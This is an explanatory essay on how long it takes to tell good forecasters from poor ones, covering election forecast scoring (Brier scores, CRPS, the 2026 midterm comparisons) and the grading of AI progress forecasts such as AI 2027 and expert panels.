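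FiveThirtyEight named the winner in three of the four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020, so one analysis uses 75% accuracy as an example and compares it with coin flipping. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead of the coin and a 12.5% chance (0.25 × 0.5) of being behind. Otherwise they are tied. The chance of being ahead reaches 95% only after 24 elections.

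| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

Much of this wait comes from the pundit's luck. Someone guessing by coin flip can call four winners in a row, so it can take many elections for a better forecaster to pull ahead. But we already know that a coin is right half the time, so we can compare the forecaster with that rate instead. If the forecaster only has to be right in more than half of the elections, one who is right 75% of the time has a 95% chance of passing after nine elections, which takes 36 years instead of 96.

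### Working out one row

The second comparison scores probabilities instead of named winners. In it, every election has a favourite whose true chance of winning is 89%, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A perfect forecaster gives 89% each time, and a rival always gives some lower probability. The aim is to find how long it takes for the perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of having the better average Brier score.

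If a share f of the favourites win, someone who always says p has an average Brier score of

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = p² − 2pf + f

Comparing this for two forecasters who always say a and b, with a the higher number, shows that a has the better score whenever

f > (a + b)/2

So the higher forecast wins if the share of favourites who win is above the midpoint of the two forecasts. Against a rival who always says 50%, the midpoint is 69.5%. Over seven elections the favourite must therefore win at least five, which allows up to two upsets:

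- no upsets: 0.89⁷ = 0.442
- one upset: 7 × 0.11 × 0.89⁶ = 0.383
- two upsets: 21 × 0.11² × 0.89⁵ = 0.142

These add up to 0.967. With six elections the favourite must still win five, and the probability is only 0.866. Seven elections, or 28 years, is therefore the first point above 95%, as Grimmer and colleagues found. The probability does not rise steadily with more elections. After nine it drops back to 93%, because the favourite must then win seven.

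| Rival always says | Years until the perfect forecaster is probably ahead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28 |
| 60% | 32 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 80% | 492 |
| 85% | 2,588 |

The wait in the last row is so long because 87%, the midpoint between 85% and 89%, is only two points from each, so the favourites' observed win rate has to fall reliably within two points of the true rate. That requires a standard error of about 1.2 points, which takes roughly 660 elections, or 647 by exact calculation.

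Grimmer and colleagues mistakenly argue that absolute error gives the same number of years as the Brier score, because squared error always rises when absolute error rises. That is true of a single forecast but not of averages over several. With absolute error, the higher forecast scores better whenever the favourites win more than half the time. The perfect forecaster would then have a 97% chance of being ahead of every rival in the table after three elections, or 12 years. The shorter wait is still not a good reason to use absolute error, since a forecaster who always said 100% would beat the perfect one on that measure.

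### Simulated elections

Real forecasters also publish probabilities for each state. To see how much these help, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate state-by-state election results, with the model's correlations between states, every four years for 4,000 years. One forecaster knows the model exactly. The others use the 2020 forecasts from the website The Cycle, *The Economist* and the betting exchange PredictIt, and FiveThirtyEight's own 2016 forecast. The table shows how many years pass before the better forecaster's lead is distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level.

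| Rival | State Brier score | States called correctly | Electoral votes, squared error | Electoral votes, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 56 | 108 | 116 | 156 |
| The Cycle | 68 | 220 | 2,116 | 2,612 |
| The Economist | 84 | 1,268 | 1,208 | more than 4,000 |
| PredictIt | 88 | 92 | 132 | 176 |

The state Brier score takes the fewest years in every row because it uses the most information. Even so, it takes 56 years to show that a four-year-old forecast of a different election is worse than one that is exactly right.

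The simulation assumes that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model is correct, so it can't show which of these forecasters is better in reality. It also repeats the 2020 election a thousand times with the same polls and economy. Because real elections and the models both change, Grimmer and colleagues regard their figures as underestimates.

### What forecasters replied

Andrew Gelman, who has worked on *The Economist*'s model, responded in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*. He agreed that nobody can rank two reasonable forecasts by their accuracy, even when one is his own: "there's just no way to know". But he rejected the idea that it would take decades to show that a forecaster does better than a coin flip, because that comparison counts only who won, and forecasters also predict the margin. If a method predicted that 1984 would be lopsided and 2000 would be close, that is evidence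 of skill that a list of winners leaves out. He also questioned why a forecaster should need a 95% chance of being ahead of the coin.

Grimmer and colleagues replied with the example of Steven Rosenstone, a political scientist who built a forecasting model in 1983. If such a model started in 1980 and picked the winner 85% of the time, it would take until 2028 to show that it was better than a coin flip. It would take even longer to show that it was better than a pundit who knew which elections were lopsided. Gelman answered that Rosenstone's merit was in predicting the vote margins.

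G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, objected for a different reason. He argued that state results distinguish a serious forecaster from a coin-flipper almost at once, because a coin-flipper would often get Wyoming wrong and no serious forecaster does. He suggested a harder test, comparing forecasters with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time.

For 2024, that rival would have given each state, and Washington DC, a 90% chance of voting for the party that won it in 2020. Six states switched, so the rival's average Brier score would have been 0.104. Someone who said 50% in the seven swing states and 99% for the favourite everywhere else would have scored 0.034. But if no state had switched, the rival would have scored 0.01 and won easily. All six switched in the same direction, probably for much the same reasons, so one election can't settle this comparison either.

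The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed testing forecasting models against betting markets. An imaginary trader with a fixed budget buys and sells on a market according to a model's forecasts, and the trader's profit measures the model's accuracy. Sethi suspected that a trader who treated elections as coin flips would lose a lot of money. A market provides prices on every day of the campaign, but the final payout still depends on a single outcome.

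Gelman also thought that forecasts have uses besides choosing the best forecaster. They have shown that presidential elections can be predicted to within a few points before the campaign begins, which he saw as a discovery about American politics. And people will combine the polls whether or not anyone publishes a model, so he would rather they did it well. In 1988, for instance, Michael Dukakis led in the polls, but a political scientist told Gelman that George Bush was the favourite because of the economy. Grimmer and colleagues accepted that models are useful for research and that averaging polls is better than relying on single ones, but they didn't think this justified the probabilities, because nobody can check them.

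Gelman's argument is convincing when a model is compared with a coin flip, and Grimmer and colleagues' when two good models are compared with each other. Knowing that both models beat a coin flip does little to help a reader choose between them in October.

### Whether congressional races count

Testing forecasters on other elections could shorten the wait if skill in those elections carries over to presidential ones. Nate Silver's 2026 midterm model, FLIPR, forecasts about 500 races for Congress and governor. In his newsletter, Silver Bulletin, he writes that these results are less correlated than state results in a presidential election because each race has different candidates. In 2018, for example, Democrats did well nationally but lost Senate seats in rural states. Some of the model's code dates from 2010, and he presents this long record as something most competitors lack.

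More independent outcomes per election would help, but Grimmer and colleagues doubt that the results tell us much about presidential forecasts. Silver's account partly supports this doubt. His presidential model relies almost entirely on polls by election day, while FLIPR is closer to an even blend of polls and other information, such as fundraising and incumbency. This is partly because many House districts have hardly any polls. A modeller could be very good at weighing a candidate's fundraising and never need that skill for a presidential race.

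Silver wrote in *SBSQ #12* (Silver Bulletin, 2024) that polls had been biased against Trump in 2016 and 2020 but basically unbiased in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. He used this to argue that nobody can predict the direction of the next error. The pattern also means that a good record in those two midterms is weak evidence of how well a model performs when every poll is wrong in the same direction, which is what makes presidential forecasts fail.

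An error shared by all the polls can decide who controls a chamber. On the morning of the 2026 vote, Political Wire quoted Morris's estimate that Democrats would win 54 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in 2018 and 2022, but only 50, short of a majority, if they missed as in recent presidential years.

Past results also come from a model that keeps changing. Silver rebuilt most of his midterm model in 2018 and altered it in 2022 and again in 2026. A publication's record can be an even less reliable guide. Morris built *The Economist*'s 2020 model and then left, so the magazine's 2020 record is weak evidence about the Senate forecast it published in 2026.

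Congressional results are weaker evidence about presidential forecasting if skill carries over only partly. Suppose they favour forecaster A over B by 10 to 1. If you trusted the two equally before, A is now 91% likely to be the better congressional forecaster. Suppose there is also an even chance that the better congressional forecaster is the better presidential one, and that otherwise the congressional record is no guide to presidential skill. The probability that A is better at presidential elections is then 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 70%, so the odds are 2.4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

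Presidential primaries add dozens of contests every four years, but the same kind of discount applies to them. The discount should probably be larger for primaries, since party labels don't help predict a contest within one party.

### Scoring the 2026 races one by one

The 2026 midterms produced hundreds of results, and several people scored them within days. They reached different answers because they scored different things.

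On 5 November Morris ranked eight forecasters and the betting markets on six measures of accuracy, and placed his own site, FiftyPlusOne, second overall, behind Silver Bulletin. In the individual House races, he found that the markets had a slight edge for much of the summer and his model caught up in the autumn. The next day, he reported that *The New York Times* had found FiftyPlusOne the most accurate over the last 90 days as a whole. The markets did better only near election day in the newspaper's race-by-race analysis.

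In *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (2026), the mathematician Mark McClure scored forecasts made the day before the vote in 415 House districts. Polymarket had an average Brier score of 0.0249 and Silver's FLIPR had 0.0285. To see whether the gap of 0.0036 was luck, McClure drew 415 districts at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap, 100,000 times. The standard error was 0.0024, so Polymarket's lead was about 1.5 standard errors. McClure called that an advantage but not a decisive one.

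The real uncertainty is probably larger. McClure drew districts one at a time, which treats them as independent, but the three districts where the two forecasters differed most were all in North Carolina. Something about that state, perhaps a shared error in FLIPR's estimate for it, may explain much of the gap. He also left out districts without a final result, which tend to be the closest. The total gap over 415 districts is 1.5, a little more than the penalty for one confident forecast that turns out completely wrong.

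McClure notes that Silver had published a comparison in which models did better than the markets. Silver looked at projected margins in Senate races over the course of the campaign and also discussed governors' races. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that the markets had mostly beaten late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Beating late polls is easier than it sounds, because a poll only measures opinion, while modelers and traders can combine the same poll with other information.

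| Who compared them | What they scored | When the forecasts dated from | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Six measures combined | Various dates | Silver Bulletin, then FiftyPlusOne |
| *The New York Times* | Individual races | The last 90 days | FiftyPlusOne, but markets near the end |
| McClure | 415 House races | The day before | Polymarket over Silver Bulletin |
| Silver | Projected Senate margins | The whole campaign | Models over markets |
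| Williams | Winners of several key races | Just before the vote | Markets over late polls |

All five results can be true at once. August scores are useful for deciding whom to trust in August, and final-day scores for betting on the last evening, but no single row shows who the best forecaster is.

### What a score of zero would mean

The race-level scores look close to zero, which makes it tempting to read them as near perfection. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a score above 0, contrary to Morris's post of 5 November. His own Senate forecast gave Democrats a 79% chance, and if that was exactly right, the score he should have expected was

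0.79 × 0.21² + 0.21 × 0.79² = 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166

He received 0.04 because Democrats won, and would have received 0.62 if they had lost. Only a forecaster who says 0% or 100% every time and is never wrong scores 0.

A low average Brier score mostly reflects how many races were easy. Polymarket's 0.0249 in McClure's comparison is about what someone would get by being certain and right in 374 districts and saying 50% in the other 41. To test calibration, the score should be compared with the one the forecaster's own probabilities imply, which is the average of p(1 − p) over all the races. A score well above that number suggests overconfidence, while one well below it suggests that the forecaster was too cautious or that the favourites had a lucky year. A forecaster who gives 80% to twenty favourites and sees all of them win gets 0.04 instead of the expected 0.16, which suggests excessive caution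 if the races were independent.

### Grading your own forecasts

Morris published his grades two days after the vote, on the site he was grading, in a post that also sold subscriptions. He was open about some limits, admitting that his model missed some races and came second on his own combined measure. But anyone grading their own work chooses the measures after seeing the results, and that choice can decide which forecaster scores best.

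Suppose eight equally skilled forecasters each have the same chance of coming first on each of six independent measures. The chance that a particular forecaster comes first on at least one measure is 1 − (7/8)⁶, or 55%. With twelve measures, easily reached by combining two chambers, three dates and two kinds of score, it is 80%. Real measures overlap, so the true chances are lower. Even so, a headline about a win on one measure is weak evidence when the author could have picked from many.

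In describing his 2026 model on FiftyPlusOne, Morris cites tests by outsiders to claim the best presidential model of 2020 and the best House and Senate models of 2024. For the 2024 presidential race, he points to his model's chance of Trump winning the popular vote, which was about 30%, against about 25% on the betting markets. Trump won it, so the result favours Morris's model over the markets by 1.2 to 1. But his model looked better on the popular vote than on the electoral college, which decides who becomes president.

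Long waits for evidence make this kind of selection more attractive. Gelman, Morris and colleagues argued in 2020 that because calibration is so hard to test, incentives can shape a forecast, especially how much uncertainty the forecaster admits to. A site may prefer a number that moves if it wants attention, or a number near 50% if it fears embarrassment. In either case, it will take decades to get clear statistical evidence of whether the site's forecasts are calibrated.

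The remedy is to choose the measures before the results are known. Princeton Election Consortium's *A Presidential/downticket prediction challenge* did this before the 2012 presidential election, naming five benchmarks for comparing polls, economic models, markets and experts. In 2026, *The forecast scorecard*, from the small forecaster Akashic, similarly promised a Brier score, a calibration curve, a list of every missed race and the error in Akashic's seat forecast, all calculated by comparing locked, timestamped forecasts with certified results. It claimed no earlier score, because Akashic had not published forecasts in 2018 or 2022, and running a new model on old elections is a much easier test.

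It is even better if someone else keeps the forecasts. Call the Map's *Every forecast, side by side* (2026) lists the forecasts of eight models and two markets as published on the morning of 3 November. It covers every Senate and governor race and the 75 closest House races. Call the Map is not a neutral judge, since it is one of the eight models, but anyone can score the forecasts using a measure they announced beforehand.

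### Calibration on AI questions

Metaculus publishes a calibration chart of its community's forecasts on thousands of settled questions about politics, economics, science and other subjects. The chart has the same weakness as FiveThirtyEight's pooled record. If the community were overconfident about AI but not about elections, there could be too few AI questions for the overconfidence to be visible in the chart.

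Records that cover only AI forecasts are much smaller. The *State of AI Report* has graded 69 predictions, but it states them without probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. Even with probabilities, 69 forecasts spread over five bins would leave about 14 in each, and the error bar at 70% would extend 24 points in either direction. The AI Forecast Ledger had five settled forecasts in August 2026, too few to fill even one bin.

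How many would be enough? Take two forecasters who answer the same independent AI questions, one always saying 20% and the other always saying 30%. The midpoint rule from the presidential example still applies, so the lower forecaster has the better Brier score if fewer than 25% of the events happen. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the midpoint must be 1.645 standard errors from the true frequency, which gives

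number of questions = (1.645 / 0.05)² × q(1 − q)

where q is the true frequency and 0.05 is its distance from the midpoint. If q is 20%, the answer is about 173 questions. If q is 30%, it is about 227. The likelihood ratio gives a similar picture. Each question adds only a little evidence on average, and it takes between 105 and 120 questions for the typical ratio to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who is right.

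A platform that settled 100 AI questions a year could collect this many in about two years if they were independent. Correlated questions count for fewer, as the effective number of outcomes measures, and the wait grows quickly:

| Correlation between questions in a year | Independent outcomes per year | Years to separate 20% from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.7–2.3 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 10–14 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 36–47 |
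| 0.4 | 2.5 | 70–92 |

At a correlation of 0.4, two people who disagree mildly about AI would need about as long to settle their disagreement as a 75% forecaster needs to beat a coin flip in presidential elections. The table also assumes that surprises in one year are unrelated to those in the next. If a forecaster underrates the pace of AI every year, and the pace keeps changing, these figures are too low.

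Larger disagreements take far fewer questions to settle. Separating a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 50% takes about 6 independent questions if 10% is right and about 17 if 50% is right. Someone comparing two AI forecasters within a few years should therefore look for the questions on which they differ most, drawn from as many unrelated areas as possible. A hundred more questions on which they say 20% and 30% would add very little.

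## Scoring quantities instead of yes-or-no outcomes

A scorer can learn more from each event if forecasters predict a number as well as a yes-or-no outcome. Andrew Gelman made this point as part of his defence of election forecasts, arguing that a forecaster who expected a landslide in 1984 and a close race in 2000 deserves credit for anticipating the margins, which a count of correct winners leaves out.

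### Intervals and the ranked probability score

Suppose two forecasters both expect a candidate to win by 3 points. The cautious one gives the margin a standard deviation of 4 points, which makes the candidate's chance of winning 77%. The confident one uses 1.5 points, which makes the chance 98%. The candidate then loses by 1 point.

The simplest check is whether the outcome fell inside a range the forecaster stated. An 80% interval is a range the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On a bell curve it extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the middle, so the cautious forecaster's interval runs from −2.1 to +8.1 and the confident one's from +1.1 to +4.9. Only the cautious interval contains the result of −1. Interval coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome, and for 80% intervals it should be close to 80%.

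Coverage is a weak test by itself. A forecaster who knows nothing can reach 80% coverage by stating an interval from −100 to +100 eight times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the other two times. Estimating coverage also takes many outcomes, since its standard error over ten independent elections is about 13 percentage points.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole forecast at once. To see how it works, turn the margin into a long list of yes-or-no questions: will the margin be below −5, below −4.9, below −4.8, and so on? The forecast implies a probability for each question and the outcome settles each one, so every question has a Brier score. The CRPS multiplies each Brier score by the step between questions and adds them all up, with the steps made as small as possible:

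CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − 1(t ≥ x)]² dt

Here F(t) is the forecast probability that the margin is t or lower, x is the actual margin, and 1(t ≥ x) equals 1 when t is at least x and 0 otherwise. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum has an exact formula:

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (x − μ)/σ

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. For the cautious forecaster, z is −1 and the terms in the bracket add up to 0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564 = 0.602. Multiplying by 4 gives about 2.4. For the confident forecaster, z is −2.67 and the terms add up to 2.646 + 0.023 − 0.564 = 2.105. Multiplying by 1.5 gives about 3.2.

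A lower CRPS is better, and the score is in the same units as the forecast, here percentage points. A forecaster who predicts "+3" with no uncertainty gets a CRPS of 4, the size of the miss. The score is proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe.

| Result | Brier score, cautious | Brier score, confident | CRPS, cautious | CRPS, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
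| Loses by 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Wins by 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wins by 3 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wins by 9 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The Brier score for naming the winner is the same in the last three rows. If the candidate wins by 9 points, the confident forecaster has a nearly perfect Brier score, even though the margin is four of their standard deviations from their forecast. The CRPS penalises that miss. With these two forecasts, the confident forecaster has the better CRPS only if the miss is smaller than about 2.1 points.

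### Polls against fundamentals

Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts of the two-party vote share with the results, both for forecasters who rely on polls and for political scientists who rely on fundamentals such as the economy. The table shows the size of the errors in percentage points. The fundamentals column averages the errors of ten to sixteen models in each year.

| Year | Fundamentals, averaged | FiveThirtyEight | Princeton Election Consortium | The Economist |
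|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | – |
| 2012 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – |
| 2016 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.90 | – |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 2.10 |

Over all four elections the poll-based forecasts missed by 0.9 points on average and the fundamentals by 1.0. The order reversed halfway through. In 2008 and 2012 the polls missed by about 0.5 points and the fundamentals by 1.7, but in 2016 and 2020 the polls missed by 1.2 and the fundamentals by 0.3. (Grimmer and colleagues' caption puts the poll error for 2008 and 2012 below 0.1, which doesn't match the errors they list.)

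Two features of the comparison make the fundamentals look better. Averaging many models lets their errors cancel, so the 0.09 for 2020 could include one model that was 3 points too high and another that was 3 points too low. The comparison also starts in 2008, when the poll-based sites began, and in the four elections before that, the averaged fundamentals missed by 3.4, 1.4, 5.0 and 2.9 points. But political scientists usually publish these forecasts weeks or months before the vote, while the poll-based figures include polls taken up to the last day, so a fundamentals forecast that only matches the final polls is still useful.

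Four elections are too few to show which method is better. The fundamentals' error was larger than that year's average poll-based error by 1.8 points in 2008 and 0.5 in 2012, then smaller by 0.3 in 2016 and 1.3 in 2020. The average gap is 0.2 points in favour of the polls, with a standard error of about 0.7. If the true gap were 0.2 and the yearly differences kept varying as much, it would take about 180 elections, or 720 years, for the gap to reach two standard errors.

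### How long a two-point bias takes to show

Margins reveal a persistent bias faster than winners do. Suppose one forecaster is unbiased and another overstates the Democratic margin by 2 points in every election. The unbiased forecaster has the lower average squared error if the results, on average, fall less than 1 point from the unbiased forecast in the rival's direction. If actual margins vary around the unbiased forecast with standard deviation σ, the unbiased forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead after

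number of elections = (1.645 × σ / 1)²

With σ at 4 points, scoring the forecast margins takes 44 elections to separate the unbiased forecaster from the biased one. Converting both forecasts into win probabilities and comparing Brier scores takes 130 elections if the true expected margin is +3, in which case the unbiased forecaster gives a 77% chance of winning and the biased one gives 89%.

| True expected margin | Unbiased and biased win probabilities | Elections needed, scoring margins | Elections needed, scoring winners |
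|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 69% | 44 | 74 |
| +3 | 77% and 89% | 44 | 130 |
| +10 | 99.4% and 99.9% | 44 | about 2,800 |

Scoring margins instead of winners helps most in safe races, because the favourite nearly always wins whether or not the forecast is biased. In an even race the advantage is less than a factor of two.

The wait also depends on the typical size of forecast errors. FiveThirtyEight's four national misses correspond to a typical error of about 2 points in the margin, since an error of 1 point in one candidate's vote share changes the margin by 2. With σ at 2.06, a two-point bias would take 12 elections, or 48 years, to show in the margins and 25 elections to show in the winners of even races. Having many state margins helps less than one might expect, because in any single year, a polling error shared by all the states looks exactly like a permanent bias.

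### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

Forecasts about AI often concern quantities too. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop, ending with rapid progress during 2027 from AI that fully automates programming to superintelligence. The scenario included enough numbers for Kokotajlo and colleagues to grade it later.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which the group behind the scenario published in early 2026, expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The individual results varied widely:

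- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast.
- The scenario had leading AI companies worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
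- The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's own model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The overall pace depends on how the graders average these results. Averaging within each category first, then across categories, gives 58% to 66%, depending on whether they use means or medians. Averaging all fifteen predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders prefer the lower figures because the direct average gives computing power almost as much weight as all the other subjects combined. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as forecast.

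The choice shifts the implied date by about a year. The scenario's year of rapid progress ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 33 months become about 51, which puts the end in mid-2029, while at 84% they become 39, which puts it in mid-2028. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved its own estimate of the end to mid-2030.

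The grade for how much AI speeds up research software is also debatable. After publishing the scenario, AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so its estimate for late 2025 came out near its original figure for early 2025. The group told a reader that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

A pace is easy to understand, but it isn't a proper score. The scenario describes one path with no spread around it, so nobody can calculate its coverage or give credit for expressing uncertainty. Its authors later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so events can run behind the scenario and still be close to what they expected.

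Later gradings were higher. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published that November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, the speed-up in AI progress caused by AI itself. They based this on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, from which they inferred that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

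The November result covers only one quantity, which nobody can measure directly, so it doesn't grade the whole scenario again. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92.

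### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran the 2025 survey of 421 people whose median forecasts were too high on some measures and too low on others. In late 2024 and early 2025, they predicted where these measures would stand at the end of 2025. The participants came mainly through the newsletter and AI Digest's posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The participants do not represent the public or AI researchers in general.

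Survey respondents answered questions on five benchmarks, four of OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue, and public concern about technology. The table compares the median forecast for each numerical question with a baseline that predicts no change. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, during the survey. Where the announcement raised the best score, the starting value includes the increase.

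| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
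| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The forecasters beat a "no change" baseline on six of the seven measures, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. On the seventh, public concern, their error was about eight times the baseline's. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract far more attention than they did.

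The nearly exact forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement had a median about 30% below the outcome, and those who answered after it had a median about 10% too high. Combining the two groups produced 40%. A small group could be much further off. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), an early question on the same benchmark, had a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, with the middle half of the forecast between 52% and 78.5%. Treating that forecast as a bell curve gives a CRPS of about 16 points, compared with 25 for a forecaster who had said 65.7% with certainty.

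Some participants also gave 80% intervals. Epoch AI's figures show how often these contained the outcome:

| Measure | Intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Of the 906 intervals, 77% contained the outcome. This is weaker evidence of excellent calibration than it appears, because the intervals concern only seven outcomes, most of which are affected by AI progress. If revenue had grown threefold that year, as many participants expected, the same forecasts would probably have had much higher coverage on that question.

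### Choosing the scale

The error in a revenue forecast can be measured in dollars or as a ratio. The median forecast of $16 billion was $14.4 billion too low. A forecast of $45 billion would have been $14.6 billion too high, almost the same error in dollars. But the low forecast was off by a factor of 1.9, and the high one would have been off by a factor of 1.5. Scoring the logarithm makes more sense for a quantity that multiplies from year to year, because forecasters reason about growth rates and their uncertainty is usually proportional.

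Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, published a forecast for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence that illustrates this. Her median for the three companies' annualised revenue is $110 billion, with a 20% chance that it is below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it is above $300 billion. The lower figure is $50 billion below the median and the upper figure is $190 billion above it, but the proportions are much closer, since the median is about 1.8 times the lower figure and the upper figure is about 2.7 times the median. Scoring in dollars would let the largest possible outcomes dominate her result.

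Benchmarks have a similar problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames some of his own low forecasts on treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when a doubling from 10% to 20% would have been the fairer comparison. Doubling stops working as a comparison at high scores, since scores can't exceed 100%. The scorer has to announce the scale before the results come in, because the ranking of the forecasters can depend on it.

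The benchmark can also change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A 2025 forecast and a score from after that update don't refer to quite the same test, so a forecasting question should name the version or say what happens if the benchmark changes.

### Early results from the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts about AI from a panel of AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The outcomes are only beginning to come in. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's early results. The experts' forecasts mostly implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predicted. About half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts,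 and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened so far.

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most said 4% | Interval included the outcome | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Mostly well below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
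| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most said 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Superforecasters said $90bn | $225bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

Only the question about work tasks had reached its deadline. The other forecasts can already be proved too low, because the best score on a benchmark doesn't fall, but they can't be proved too high until the end of the year. A comparison made in October will therefore tend to find underestimates. This bias doesn't account for the benchmark results, where AI had far exceeded the forecasts months before the deadline. It matters more for revenue, where Todd suspects that his own forecast will prove too high.

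The panel's longer-range questions will take years to settle, but repeating them provides information sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's eighth round was the first to repeat a question from the opening round in 2025. That question was about how AI will affect society by 2040.

### Scoring a date that hasn't arrived

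A forecast with a distant deadline leaves out useful information about timing. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If a judge accepts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, the forecast's Brier score is 0.16. The score would have been the same if the proof had arrived in 2039. Todd's estimate for a similar event, 7% by December 2027, was more specific about timing and would score 0.86.

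To score timing, the forecaster has to spread the probability over years. The scorer can then start before the event happens, by crediting the probability that the forecaster put on "not yet". Let F(t) be the forecast chance that the event happens by the end of year t. The forecaster's probability for what has been observed is

1 − F(t) if the event hasn't happened by the end of year t

F(t) − F(t − 1) if it happened during year t

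Suppose that at the start of 2026, forecaster A gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2026, 30% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 20% later or never. Forecaster B gives it 5%, 10%, 15% and 70%.

| What has happened | A's probability | B's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet by the end of 2026 | 70% | 95% | 1.4 to 1 for B |
| Not yet by the end of 2027 | 40% | 85% | 2.1 to 1 for B |
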